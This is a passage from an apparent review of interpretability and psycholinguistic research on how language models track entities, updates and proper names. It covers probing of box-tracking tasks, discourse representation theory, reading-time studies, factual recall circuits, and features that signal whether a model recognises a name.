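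The gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Choosing among eight options is harder than answering yes or no, and "no" is usually right because most objects are in some other box. The probes for the box in question found 63% of the objects that were in it, and 57% of the objects they picked were correct. That is still far better than the same kind of probe did earlier in the text. When Tang and colleagues read the vector at the box's number in each operation, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", the probes found 29% of the contents, and only 13% of their picks were correct. The vector at the latest mention of a box therefore showed little sign of containing an up-to-date list of contents.

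A model could still apply the changes one at a time after the question arrives, with later layers handling later changes. Probes should then be able to read the contents after the first change in earlier layers than the final contents. Instead, the probes for earlier states did best in about the same layers as the probes for the final state, and were less accurate. This fits a model that combines all the changes in parallel, because the earlier states share many of their objects with the final one.

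The probing experiments are limited evidence against a running record, because their prompt had no instructions or examples and the models did poorly with it. CodeLlama rarely gave the exact contents of a box, and even Llama 3.1 70B did so only 29% of the time after one change, compared with 91% when it had two examples. A model that usually fails the task is unlikely to hold a complete table of the answers. The comparison across layers avoids part of this problem, since it used only texts for which the model had answered correctly. But there were also signs that examples in the prompt change how some models process a removal, so the search for a table is worth repeating with a prompt that includes examples.

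### How a model adds an object

The model processes "Put the watch into Box 1" much as it processes "The peach is in Box 1" in the initial description. In both cases, attention heads in the early layers link the object to the box's number, and heads in later layers use that link to answer the question. Prakash and colleagues found this kind of lookback in texts where nothing changes.

The model uses many of the same heads for the later steps in handling the initial description and the put sentence. For the early linking step, it uses mostly different heads with a similar function. When Tang and colleagues replaced groups of heads from one circuit with the corresponding groups from the other, these early heads were the most interchangeable.

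They also found that the link exists before the question. They trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had been there before, or had never been there. At the "1" in the put sentence, which comes before the question, they then erased the part of the vector that the probes relied on. When they did this in certain early layers, the model stopped naming the watch but still named the peach.

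### The remove tag

Removing an object is harder to study because the effect is an absence. Tang and colleagues compared the scores that CodeLlama gave to possible next words with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clearer that the answer would be an object. The jar's score rose less, so it fell relative to the others. Surprisingly, a removed object's score also fell relative to the others, though by less, when the question was about a box the object had never been in.

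The probes could detect the jar's removal from Box 2 at two places in the removal sentence, the word "jar" and the number "2". When the researchers erased this information at "jar", the model again listed the jar among the contents of Box 2. Erasing it at "2" did not change the answer, even though the vector there encoded more accurately which box the removal applied to.

They concluded that the model puts a "remove tag" on the object, which suppresses the object everywhere, whatever box the sentence names. This flaw doesn't show up in the original task because each object occurs in only one box, so a model that suppresses a removed object everywhere still gets every answer right.

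A move seems to combine the two operations. The model adds a remove tag at the word "apple" and a link at the number of the apple's new box. This combination does not fully explain why the tag doesn't also hide the apple in its new box. Presumably the new link is strong enough to outweigh the tag.

Training on code does not seem to be responsible. The researchers saw the same pattern of scores in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tried, including two that they list as trained without code.

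### Three failures that the tag predicts

If this account is right, models should fail on texts where suppressing an object everywhere gives the wrong answer. The researchers wrote three kinds of such texts, 300 of each. In the table, the failure rate is how often the model wrongly left out the object. The repair rate is the share of those failures that the researchers fixed by cancelling the tag, using whichever single layer worked best.

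| Text | Correct answer | Failure rate (13B / 70B) | Repair rate (13B / 70B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove the hat from Box 0. | The hat is still in Box 3 | 0.84 / 0.49 | 0.66 / 0.59 |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill. The text removes the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still contains a pill | 0.56 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts the peach in Box 0. | The peach is in Box 0 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.50 |

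Some of these failures may be ordinary omissions, since CodeLlama often leaves objects out even when the text removes nothing. The repairs are better evidence, because cancelling the tag brought back the missing object in most of the failures in the first two kinds of text. The tag must therefore have been a large part of the cause there.

The hat is a questionable test, because a human reader might also decide that the writer named the wrong box and meant the hat in Box 3. The two pills are a fairer test. In Heim's theory, each pill would have its own card, and removing one pill would leave the other's card unchanged. CodeLlama seems to attach the removal to the word "pill" instead, and so loses both.

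The 70B model failed on the returning peach in only about three of 300 texts (a rate of 0.01), too few for its repair rate there to mean much. Getting this right requires taking account of the order of the two operations, which a tag that only suppresses the word cannot do, so the larger model must have some further mechanism. Tang and colleagues did find weaker signs of removal specific to one box. The tag looks like a shortcut that models rely on less as they get larger. Both models are well behind today's best systems, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how those systems perform.

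### What a swap re-links, and when

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied what happens to binding IDs when two boxes swap contents. In their example, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model is asked what Box R contains.

If the model updated its record at the swap, Box R would have a link to the sock by the end of that sentence. The alternative is that every object keeps its original ID, and the model uses the swap to redirect the search when the question arrives. With IDs 1, 2 and 3 for the three original pairs, the redirection is:

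ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1, ρ(3) = 3

answer for the box with ID k = the object whose original ID is ρ(k)

Box R has ID 1, so the model looks for the object with ID 2 and finds the sock at its first mention. The link from the box in the question to a stored pair changes, while the pairs themselves stay the same.

Oh and Demberg's patching experiments support the second account. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the word's original mention, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. When the researchers asked about each box in turn, patching the full stop after the swap affected the answer for only one box, whereas patching the colon after "Answer" affected all three.

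The strong effect at the colon proves little, because everything the model uses for its answer has to pass through that token. The narrow effect at the full stop is more informative, because changing a vector that held a complete updated record should have changed the answers about the other boxes too. But the model could still have spread such a record over several tokens.

In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. One group of heads seems to select which pair to attend to, and Oh and Demberg tested whether it does this by matching IDs. Changing the ID these heads search for moved their attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, and changing the IDs on the stored words instead moved it in 31%. If the heads match IDs, making both changes should cancel out.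 It nearly did, with attention switching in 12% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change.

This is the same logic that Feng and Steinhardt used when they swapped the IDs of names and countries. The results are less clear in the other models. The effects were much smaller in Gemma 3 12B, and the changes did not cancel out in the two Llama models. The experiments also test only swaps, mostly one per text, and don't include cases where an object disappears. They are good evidence that at least one model re-links things on demand, but weaker evidence that models in general do.

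### Why a running record is hard for a transformer

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the design of transformers makes it hard to keep a running record. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, describe tracking as repeated updating:

new state = f(old state, new input)

Suppose each update depends on the one before it, and a model has worked out the state after the first change by layer 10. Later tokens can use that result only from layer 11 on, because information never flows back to earlier layers. The state after the second change will be in layer 11 or above, and the state after the third higher still. With enough changes, the model runs out of layers.

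Problems can start well before that. In one of their examples, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. They attribute this to the model settling on "river bank" only in its deeper layers. When it processes the later question, the shallower layers cannot use that result and fall back on the usual association between banks and cash machines. They note that newer models make this mistake much less often.

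Models can avoid the limit in several ways, as Mozer and colleagues acknowledge. One is to combine changes in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds for n changes. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that the number of layers needed for one such tracking task grows with the logarithm of the number of changes. Twelve operations would take about four rounds, and CodeLlama has far more layers than that, so the depth limit alone cannot explain why its vectors contain no table of the boxes. But these proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them.

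A model can also look things up in the earlier text, or track each entity separately. Both fit the results of the box experiments. Models that reason in writing before they answer can write down the contents of each box, which gives the shallow layers the deep layers' result as new text. Mozer and colleagues consider this wasteful for simple inferences that people make without thinking. They prefer recurrent designs, which feed the results of deep layers back into shallow ones. A recurrent model might well keep a running record, so the findings about today's transformers would not necessarily apply to it.

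### Separate entries at each mention

Together, these experiments are good evidence against the claim that models keep a running table in a single vector, at least for the models and prompts tested. They also count against the weaker claim that the latest mention of a box holds a list of its current contents. Tang and colleagues trained probes to detect a growing list of removals, but the probes did little better than chance.

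The model could still make a separate entry at each mention. For example, "The peach is in Box 1" would leave one small record and "Put the watch into Box 1" another, and the model would combine them only when someone asked about Box 1. The experiments with boxes support this, because the tags for the watch and the jar were in place before the question, and the answer changed when the researchers erased them. Oh and Demberg's explanation of the swap also depends on IDs that the model assigned earlier.

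Descriptions of people provide similar evidence. *Slot Machines* gave Qwen3 32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The vectors at Bob's sentence also held a copy of Alice's trait, stored in a different direction from Bob's own. This copy helped the model say who came after Alice, but changing it had almost no effect on the model's answer about whether anyone in the list was tall. Changing the vectors at Alice's sentence did change that answer. For plain facts, the model seems to use the entry at the original mention.

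Those who think models work on demand and those who believe in tagged entries can therefore both accept that a model labels things as it reads and relies on those labels later. They can also accept that nothing keeps its records up to date, so the model works out the current state of a box only when asked. They would still disagree about whether anything connects the separate records of one thing before the question, as a discourse referent would. Success in the boxes task does not show that the model has one entry for a box, because it can connect two records simply because both contain "Box 1".

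### What a deletion leaves behind

A transformer cannot delete entries within a text, which Karttunen's imagined device had to do. When the transformer reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it adds a mark at the second mention of the jar and leaves the first unchanged, which is why cancelling the mark was enough to bring the jar back.

The same thing happens in more realistic conversations. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models on dialogues in which users look for things like hotels and restaurants and sometimes change their minds. After a change, probes could still read the old value at its original mention with 87% to 90% accuracy, and the new value at its own mention with 89% to 94% (chance is 50%). But probes on the vector just before the model acted were close to chance at telling which value was current. The larger models often chose correctly anyway, so they must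 have had that information in a form the probes missed.

The old value also kept influencing the models after the user replaced it, though less than before. Dokme and Heck compared pairs of dialogues that contained the same value at the same place and differed only in whether the user later replaced it. When they stopped later tokens from attending to that mention, the eight models' preference for the value fell by an average of 14.7 units of log probability if it was still current and 6.3 if it had been replaced. Four turns after the replacement, four of the models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

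Some errors occur because the model uses an outdated value. Blocking the value's original mention fixed 17 of 28 such errors (61%) in Qwen 7B and 47 of 121 (39%) in Llama 8B, while blocking random or unrelated text fixed only 7% to 11%. The method can diagnose these errors but would be hard to use to correct them, because the researchers already knew which value was outdated.

This means that a retracted statement stays in context and can still affect the model's answers. If a web page makes a false claim about a company and a later message corrects it, the model still has both, and has to give the correction more weight every time the company comes up. To delete the claim, the software would have to remove it from the text and have the model reprocess everything after it.

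Everything in the text survives in this basic sense, with or without a proper name. If an entry lasts longer with a name than with a description, it must be because later text can reach it more easily. A name might even be a weakness, though none of these experiments tested this. If a removal suppresses a name as it suppresses "pill", a correction about one Alice could affect what the model reports about another.

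## Why linguists expect a proper name to outlast a description

If a named thing is easier to refer back to than a described one, the reason may be how names work in language generally. In some linguistic theories, a name's referent stays accessible where other referents are lost, and psychologists have measured how easily readers bring a named character back to mind. Both kinds of work concern people, so they can only suggest what to look for in a model.

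### Promotion to the outermost box

In discourse representation theory, a pronoun in a later sentence cannot refer back to something introduced within the scope of "every" or a negation, unless a name introduced it. *Proper Names* (Burchardt, Walter and colleagues, 2003) gives the standard example, "Every man likes Mary. She is kind," in which "she" can refer to Mary.

```
+----------------------------------+
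| y   z                            |
+----------------------------------+
| Mary(y)                          |
| +--------+      +-------------+  |
| | x      |      |             |  |
| +--------+  =>  +-------------+  |
| | man(x) |      | likes(x, y) |  |
| +--------+      +-------------+  |
| kind(z)                          |
| z = y                            |
+----------------------------------+
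```

The arrow means that the right-hand box must hold for every man x. Mary's name occurs in the part of the sentence that "every" governs, but her referent y goes in the outermost box, where "she" can pick it up. By contrast, "she" has no such referent to pick up in "Every man likes a woman. She is kind" if each man may like a different woman.

```
+----------------------------------+
| z                                |
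+----------------------------------+
| +--------+      +-------------+  |
| | x      |      | y           |  |
| +--------+  =>  +-------------+  |
| | man(x) |      | woman(y)    |  |
| +--------+      | likes(x, y) |  |
|                 +-------------+  |
| kind(z)                          |
| z = ?                            |
+----------------------------------+
```

Here y stays in the right-hand box, because each man may like a different woman, and "she" has nothing to refer to. (As with Karttunen's misprint, a reading about one particular woman would move y out and make the second sentence fine.)

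Burchardt and colleagues describe this promotion as also happening under "not", "if" and "or". The rule gets the examples right but does not explain them. It also supports only a contrast between names and indefinite phrases, since "Every man likes the mayor. She is kind" is as good as the version with Mary. So the boxes give a reason to expect "Mary" to outlast "a woman", but not to outlast "the mayor".

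### Names as presuppositions

Van der Sandt (1992) and Geurts (1997) developed an explanation that covers both "Mary" and "the mayor". As Maier, in *Proper names as rigid presuppositions*, sets it out, a name triggers a presupposition, which is something the speaker takes for granted. "Horace is three years old" splits into two parts:

asserted: u is three years old

presupposed: there is a u called Horace

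The hearer then has to find a place for u, trying these options in order:

1. Equate u with an existing entry that fits, preferably a nearby one.
2. If there is none, add a new entry to the outermost box.
3. If an entry there would give the wrong meaning, add it to an inner box.

The second and third options are accommodation, so a hearer who has never heard of Horace adds an entry for him. Promotion needs no separate rule on this account, because either Mary already has an entry in the outermost box or the hearer adds one there.

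The account also covers names whose referents don't end up in the outermost box. In "If a child is christened Bambi, Disney will sue Bambi's parents", the second "Bambi" refers to the imaginary child introduced in the first clause. In "If presidents were elected by alphabetical order, Aaron Aardvark might have been president", the hearer has to accommodate an Aardvark inside the supposition, since the speaker is not talking about any real person. A name's referent therefore usually goes in the outermost box, but it can stay in a more temporary one.

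Maier objects that Van der Sandt's and Geurts's approach makes names too much like descriptions. "Luke is called Luke" is true but could have been false, because Luke's parents could have chosen another name. "The person called Luke is called Luke" could not have been false, at least on its most natural reading. Their approach gives the two sentences the same meaning. Maier proposes storing information in two layers, one that determines who the name stands for and one that holds what the speaker claims about them. Bambi and Aardvark then become exceptions, in which the name's own content has to move into the layer of claims.

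### Labelled entries and chains of use

A discourse referent belongs to one text, but people also remember individuals from one conversation to the next. Kamp (2022), in *The links of causal chains*, extends discourse representation theory to cover these lasting records, which he calls entity representations. Each consists of a discourse referent, some descriptive information (such as "person" and "named Gogol"), and a set of anchors. An anchor records how the owner of the representation came into contact with the individual it represents, for example by seeing it.

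Suppose someone says they reread a story by Gogol, and the hearer doesn't know the name. In Kamp's account, the hearer opens an entry labelled "Gogol" with an anchor meaning "whoever the speaker was referring to". A hearer who already has an entry for Gogol adds an anchor to that entry instead. But people often know several people named Julia, and Kamp notes that a hearer can pick the wrong entry.

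The theory builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*. For Kripke, a name begins with a kind of baptism, when someone attaches it to a person or thing. Others learn the name from those who already use it and go on using it for the same individual. This chain of use fixes the reference, so no description has to be true of the individual. A student can refer to Lavoisier after reading a single sentence about him, even if that sentence is wrong.

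This is a better reason than the outermost box to expect a name to outlast a description. If Claire is the manager until June and Omar takes over, "the manager" will normally refer to Omar from then on, while "Claire" will still refer to Claire. The name's reference does not depend on who the manager is, so the name would outlast the description even if readers remembered both equally well.

Kamp's entries persist from one conversation to the next, so a language model's closest equivalent would be information in its weights or in an external memory store. His theory does not imply that a name strengthens the internal states a model computes while processing a single text.

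### The name advantage in readers

Sanford, Moar and Garrod (1988) gave readers two short sentences, "Claire was taking shorthand" and "The manager was dictating a letter", in either order. When people continued such texts, they usually wrote about the named character, whichever character came first. For a reading test, the researchers added a neutral sentence about the time of day, then either "She was beginning to feel hungry" or "He was beginning to feel hungry". People read the last sentence faster when the pronoun referred to Claire.

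The effect depended on the last sentence using a pronoun. When that sentence repeated a definite description instead, it made no difference whether the text had introduced the character with a name or a description (Pearson, 2001, *An investigation of theories of focusing*). Pearson also reports an unpublished experiment by Moar in which adding a job to the name, as in "Alphonso the waiter", did not change the size of the name advantage. So the advantage does not seem to come from readers having to work out what role a named character plays.

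An earlier experiment comes closer to testing durability. Anderson, Garrod and Sanford (1983) wrote a story in which a family called the Browns eat in a restaurant while a waiter hovers nearby. It then jumps ahead by forty minutes or five hours. The Browns appeared in 83.9% of readers' continuations and the waiter in 27.3%, and the waiter became less prominent after the longer jump. But the Browns always came first and were the natural main characters, and few readers would expect the waiter to matter once the meal was over.

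Such confounds are hard to avoid because readers also find it easier to access something that the text mentions first, often or recently, or puts in a prominent grammatical position (Johns, Gordon and colleagues, 2014). McDonald and Shaibe (2002), in *The accessibility of characters in single sentences*, compared the effects of names and order of mention. Readers saw a sentence such as "The butler helped Calvin at the wedding reception" and then had to recognise one of the two characters. They recognised the named character faster, even when the other came first.

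### Order, mentions and distance

*The advantage for name-designated characters during reading* (Peracchi, 2004) tested whether the advantage survives in longer passages. In one passage, a student called Christopher is about to meet a professor to discuss a paper. Several sentences about the assignment follow, without mentioning either of them. The test sentence is "Christopher was unhappy with the paper" or "The professor was unhappy with the paper". The table gives the mean reading times for such sentences in three of the experiments. The figures for number of mentions are averaged over the two orders of introduction.

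| Condition | Title (ms) | Name (ms) | Lead of the name (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title introduced first | 1840 | 1781 | 59 |
| Name introduced first | 1847 | 1748 | 99 |
| Named character mentioned more often | 2083 | 1957 | 126 |
| Titled character mentioned more often | 2037 | 2053 | −16 |
| About 11 words since last mention | 2223 | 2129 | 94 |
| About 78 words since last mention | 2153 | 2079 | 74 |

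Christopher's lead in reading time remained when the order of introduction changed, but disappeared when the text mentioned the professor eight times and Christopher four. In a separate rating study, most readers of those passages chose the professor as the main character, yet the professor had no lead in reading time.

In the experiments on order and distance, the overall lead was statistically significant across readers but not across passages (p = 0.06 and p = 0.20), so it may partly reflect the particular texts. Another experiment, with 80 students and 40 passages, produced the best result, with an average lead of about 100 ms that was significant across both readers and passages.

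Another problem is that the test sentence about the professor has an extra word. The results for number of mentions are what one would expect if that sentence simply took about 55 ms longer to read and extra mentions helped both characters equally. Sanford, Moar and Garrod avoided this problem by using pronouns in the test sentence.

If a description faded faster than a name, the name's lead should grow with distance. As distance increased, the lead fell from 94 to 74 ms on the test sentence but rose from 45 to 67 ms on the sentence after it, so there was no clear trend. Peracchi's results therefore suggest that a named character may be easier to access, but not that the memory of one fades more slowly, though even the longer distance was only 78 words.

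Peracchi proposes that "the professor" calls up both the character and everything the reader knows about professors, which readers need time to sort out, while "Christopher" calls up little besides the character. If so, a famous name should have less of an advantage, because it also calls up general knowledge. But the experiment with 80 students, which was meant to test this explanation, did not support it. Adding details about the professor, whether typical of the job or not, should have removed the name's advantage, but it did not.

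A name is also hard to recall, even if it readily brings a character to mind. Cohen and Faulkner (1986), cited by Peracchi, found that people who read short biographies had more trouble recalling names than jobs or hobbies.

### When a name makes no difference or slows readers down

Pearson found that the name advantage can disappear. In two experiments, each with 64 people, participants read a text whose last complete sentence described one character causing a reaction in another, then continued the text from a pronoun. They strongly favoured interpreting the pronoun as the character who caused the reaction if the sentence mentioned that character first, but split roughly evenly if it mentioned that character second. Whether the character had a name made no significant difference.

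In a third experiment, with 32 people, both characters were doing things, and a sentence that mentioned neither came before the continuation. This time, participants favoured the named character in either position. Pearson concludes that readers fall back on names when they lack stronger cues, and also suggests that the effect of position may fade after a sentence while the effect of a name remains, which would support the idea that names last. But the experiment changed the characters' roles and added the intervening sentence at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered.

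Referring to someone again by name can even slow readers down. In *Processing of Reference and the Structure of Language*, Gordon, Hendrick and colleagues (1999) had 40 students read texts beginning "John went to the store so that he could buy candy", or the same with "John" in place of "he". The second clause took 1,747 ms with the pronoun and 1,928 ms with the name, a difference called the repeated-name penalty. The penalty was similar in a second experiment with 40 students, but it disappeared when the text began "John and Mary went to the store". The second clause then took 1,920 ms with the name and 1,986 ms with the pronoun, a difference that was not statistically significant.

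Gordon and colleagues explain the penalty with their own version of the box theory. In their account, readers look for a pronoun's referent directly among the existing ones, but for a name they first create a new referent and then have to equate it with the old one. Van der Sandt and Geurts have the hearer look for an existing referent first, so the two accounts disagree about whether repeating a name briefly creates a duplicate.

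The penalty is compatible with the name advantage, because the advantage comes from introducing someone by name and the penalty from repeating the name later. A character introduced as John may be easy to identify from "he" and slower to identify from "John". Peracchi's test sentences mix the two effects, since they repeat the name or title.

### What the theories predict for models

If models behaved as these theories say people do, several things should follow:

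- After "Every man likes Mary", a model should readily continue with "she", but not after "Every man likes a woman" when each man may like a different one. The test also needs a version with "the mayor". If that works as well as "Mary", the result reflects presupposition in general and nothing special about names.
- An invented name should open an entry the first time it appears, even under a negation. But in a sentence like the one about Bambi, the model should treat the person as imaginary.
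- If Omar replaces Claire as manager, "Claire" should still lead the model to facts about her, and "the manager" should lead it to facts about him.
- If names make entries last longer, their lead over descriptions should grow as more text intervenes, with order, number of mentions and grammatical role held equal. The experiments on readers give little reason to expect this.
- Two people called Julia should be easier to confuse than two people with different names, and a distinctive description should sometimes work better than the name they share.

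## What a name calls up from a model's training

When a text introduces "a man in a hat", a model can draw only on those words and what it learned in training about men and hats in general. If the text introduces Michael Jordan, the model can also draw on whatever its parameters store about him. This extra information could make a famous name a stronger handle than a description. The reason would be different from the one in the experiments on readers, where Peracchi suggested that a name like "Christopher" is quick to process because it calls up little besides the character.

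### Putting the name together

Most names consist of several tokens. A model might split "Mandelbrot" into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", none of which identifies the mathematician. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the whole name is first available at "t", where attention heads in early layers bring in information from the other pieces. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that attention at a name's last token had a strong effect in GPT-J's earliest layers, probably because the model was recognising the pieces as one name.

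The last token is also where much of the recall happens. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran each one again with random noise added to the vectors for the name, and then a third time with the noise but with one vector restored to its original value. They compared the probabilities of the right answer:

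total effect = P(original run) − P(noisy run)

indirect effect = P(noisy run with one vector restored) − P(noisy run)

The noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward networks' output brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's output brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the end of its name.

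They then rewrote facts by making a lasting change to the weights of one of these networks. They treated one of its weight matrices, W, as a store that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk ≈ v. The key for the Space Needle is the network's internal state at the end of the name, averaged over several texts. To change the tower's location to Paris, they found a value that makes the model answer "Paris", then changed W to return that value for the tower's key while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

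### From the name to the fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how the fact gets from the name to the answer. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple", and describe three steps:

1. Feed-forward networks, mostly in early layers, add a wide range of information about Beats Music to the vector at "Music".
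2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to select "Apple" from the information at "Music".

For the first step, they converted the vector at the end of a name into a ranking of words. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the higher layers, almost half of the top 50 words for a typical name also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the person or thing it named. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward networks in the early layers reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

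Blocking the last token's attention to parts of the prompt reveals the other two steps. Blocking its attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers, which is why I list the relation second and the extraction third. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, so the heads do more than copy the top word from it.

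This resembles the lookback mechanism, except that Apple does not appear in the prompt. The model has added Apple to the name's vector from its own parameters, which it could not do for "a man in a hat".

### More than one route to a fact

Recall is less orderly in newer models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that have to process a name before the model can give a certain fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let some layers process her name and gave the rest the vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it did not need those other layers to process her name. They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models.

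| Measure | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer after which the name needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main route, counting the starting vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts with a second route through different layers | 80% | 83% |
| Main routes on which the researchers could read off the full name | 13% | 9% |

The second routes use deeper layers, and it is unclear whether the models ever use them without an experimenter's help. If they do, blocking a fact in one set of layers would not reliably remove it. When the researchers kept only the vector at the end of the main route, LLaMA still gave the right answer for 56% of facts and Qwen for 44%. The other answers also depended on the name's vectors in earlier layers. So even for a famous name, no single vector works like one of Heim's cards with all the facts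 already filled in.

Hochman and colleagues take the low figures in the last row to mean that a model can often recall a fact about someone without first forming an explicit state for who that person is. But their reading method may have missed that state. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, had more success by training an extra input vector that prompts a model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly from the vector at the name's last token alone, and many of the failures were close in meaning. The same method recovered only 9% of random three-token sequences, so models treat names as units in a way they don't treat arbitrary strings. A name's frequency in typical training data mattered more to recovery than its length in tokens.

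A third of the names were still missing, which counts against the common assumption that the last token holds the entire name. When the model also had the original text, it reproduced 93% of names, because it could copy them. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens also helped, which suggests that the earlier tokens hold information that the last one lacks. In ordinary use, later tokens can attend to all of the name's tokens.

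### Neurons for famous names

The most literal version of the idea that a name is a handle comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched seven models for "entity cells", single feed-forward neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity. They used 200 popular entities, including Barack Obama, Paris and the European Union. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best candidate neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of these entities.

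To test whether recall of facts about Obama depends on his neuron, they reversed its sign and tripled its strength. On their scale, recall of those facts fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing an entity's own neuron had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

They also tried the opposite, with questions like "Who is the spouse of X?" They gave "X" the average vector for all entities and then activated one neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, activating the right neuron put the correct answer among the model's top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the wrong neuron or none. This is evidence that a single early signal can give a model access to a body of stored knowledge, though the researchers chose the best strength for each entity separately, which makes the result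 look better.

The same neuron also came up for different forms of a name, including most misspellings of Obama's, variants of "FBI" and Paris in several languages. Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons identify the entity rather than a string of letters. But some of the neurons may respond largely to the last word of a name. The researchers measured them at the last token, and in their list Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The causal effects were also weaker and less consistent in the other model families.

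### Recognising a name

A model also has to detect whether it has anything stored under a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared the two groups using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's vectors into simpler components called features.

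One feature responded to known entities of all four types, including "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, after the early layers had assembled the name.

Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened these features by adding their directions to the vector at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Preventing the model from producing the "unknown" feature made it refuse far less often. The researchers had found both features in the base model, before chat training, so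 chat training probably used an existing signal rather than creating one.

The features also affect the last step in Geva and colleagues' account, in which attention heads extract facts. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Recognition therefore seems to help determine whether the model searches the name for a fact at all. The effects on refusals were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also large, about twice the usual length of the vectors.

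### Half-familiar names

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of papers on how models work internally. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises that it cannot find a record of him. The researchers traced this to a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default whenever the model replies to a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball".

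This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name weakly activated some of the same "known" features as Jordan's, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. For Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher, the "known" features stayed off and the model replied that it could not name a paper. The table shows the effects of changing the features in each study.

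| Model | Question about | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | Wilson Brown, a made-up athlete | "Known" strengthened | Invents an answer instead of declining |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Batkin's sport | "Known" strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan's sport | "Known" weakened | Sometimes gives a word that suggests uncertainty |
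| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A paper by Josh Batson | "Known" strengthened | Invents an answer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known" weakened | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy result is the most useful because the researchers removed an error the model made on its own. But the explanation is incomplete, since activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the other changes had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Both studies also used models well behind current ones, which may handle half-familiar names better.

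### One name for two things, two names for one

Recognising a name is different from identifying its bearer. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested identification in five models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They measured how well the vectors for mentions of the same entity form a cluster separate from those of other entities, with a score of 1 meaning perfect separation.

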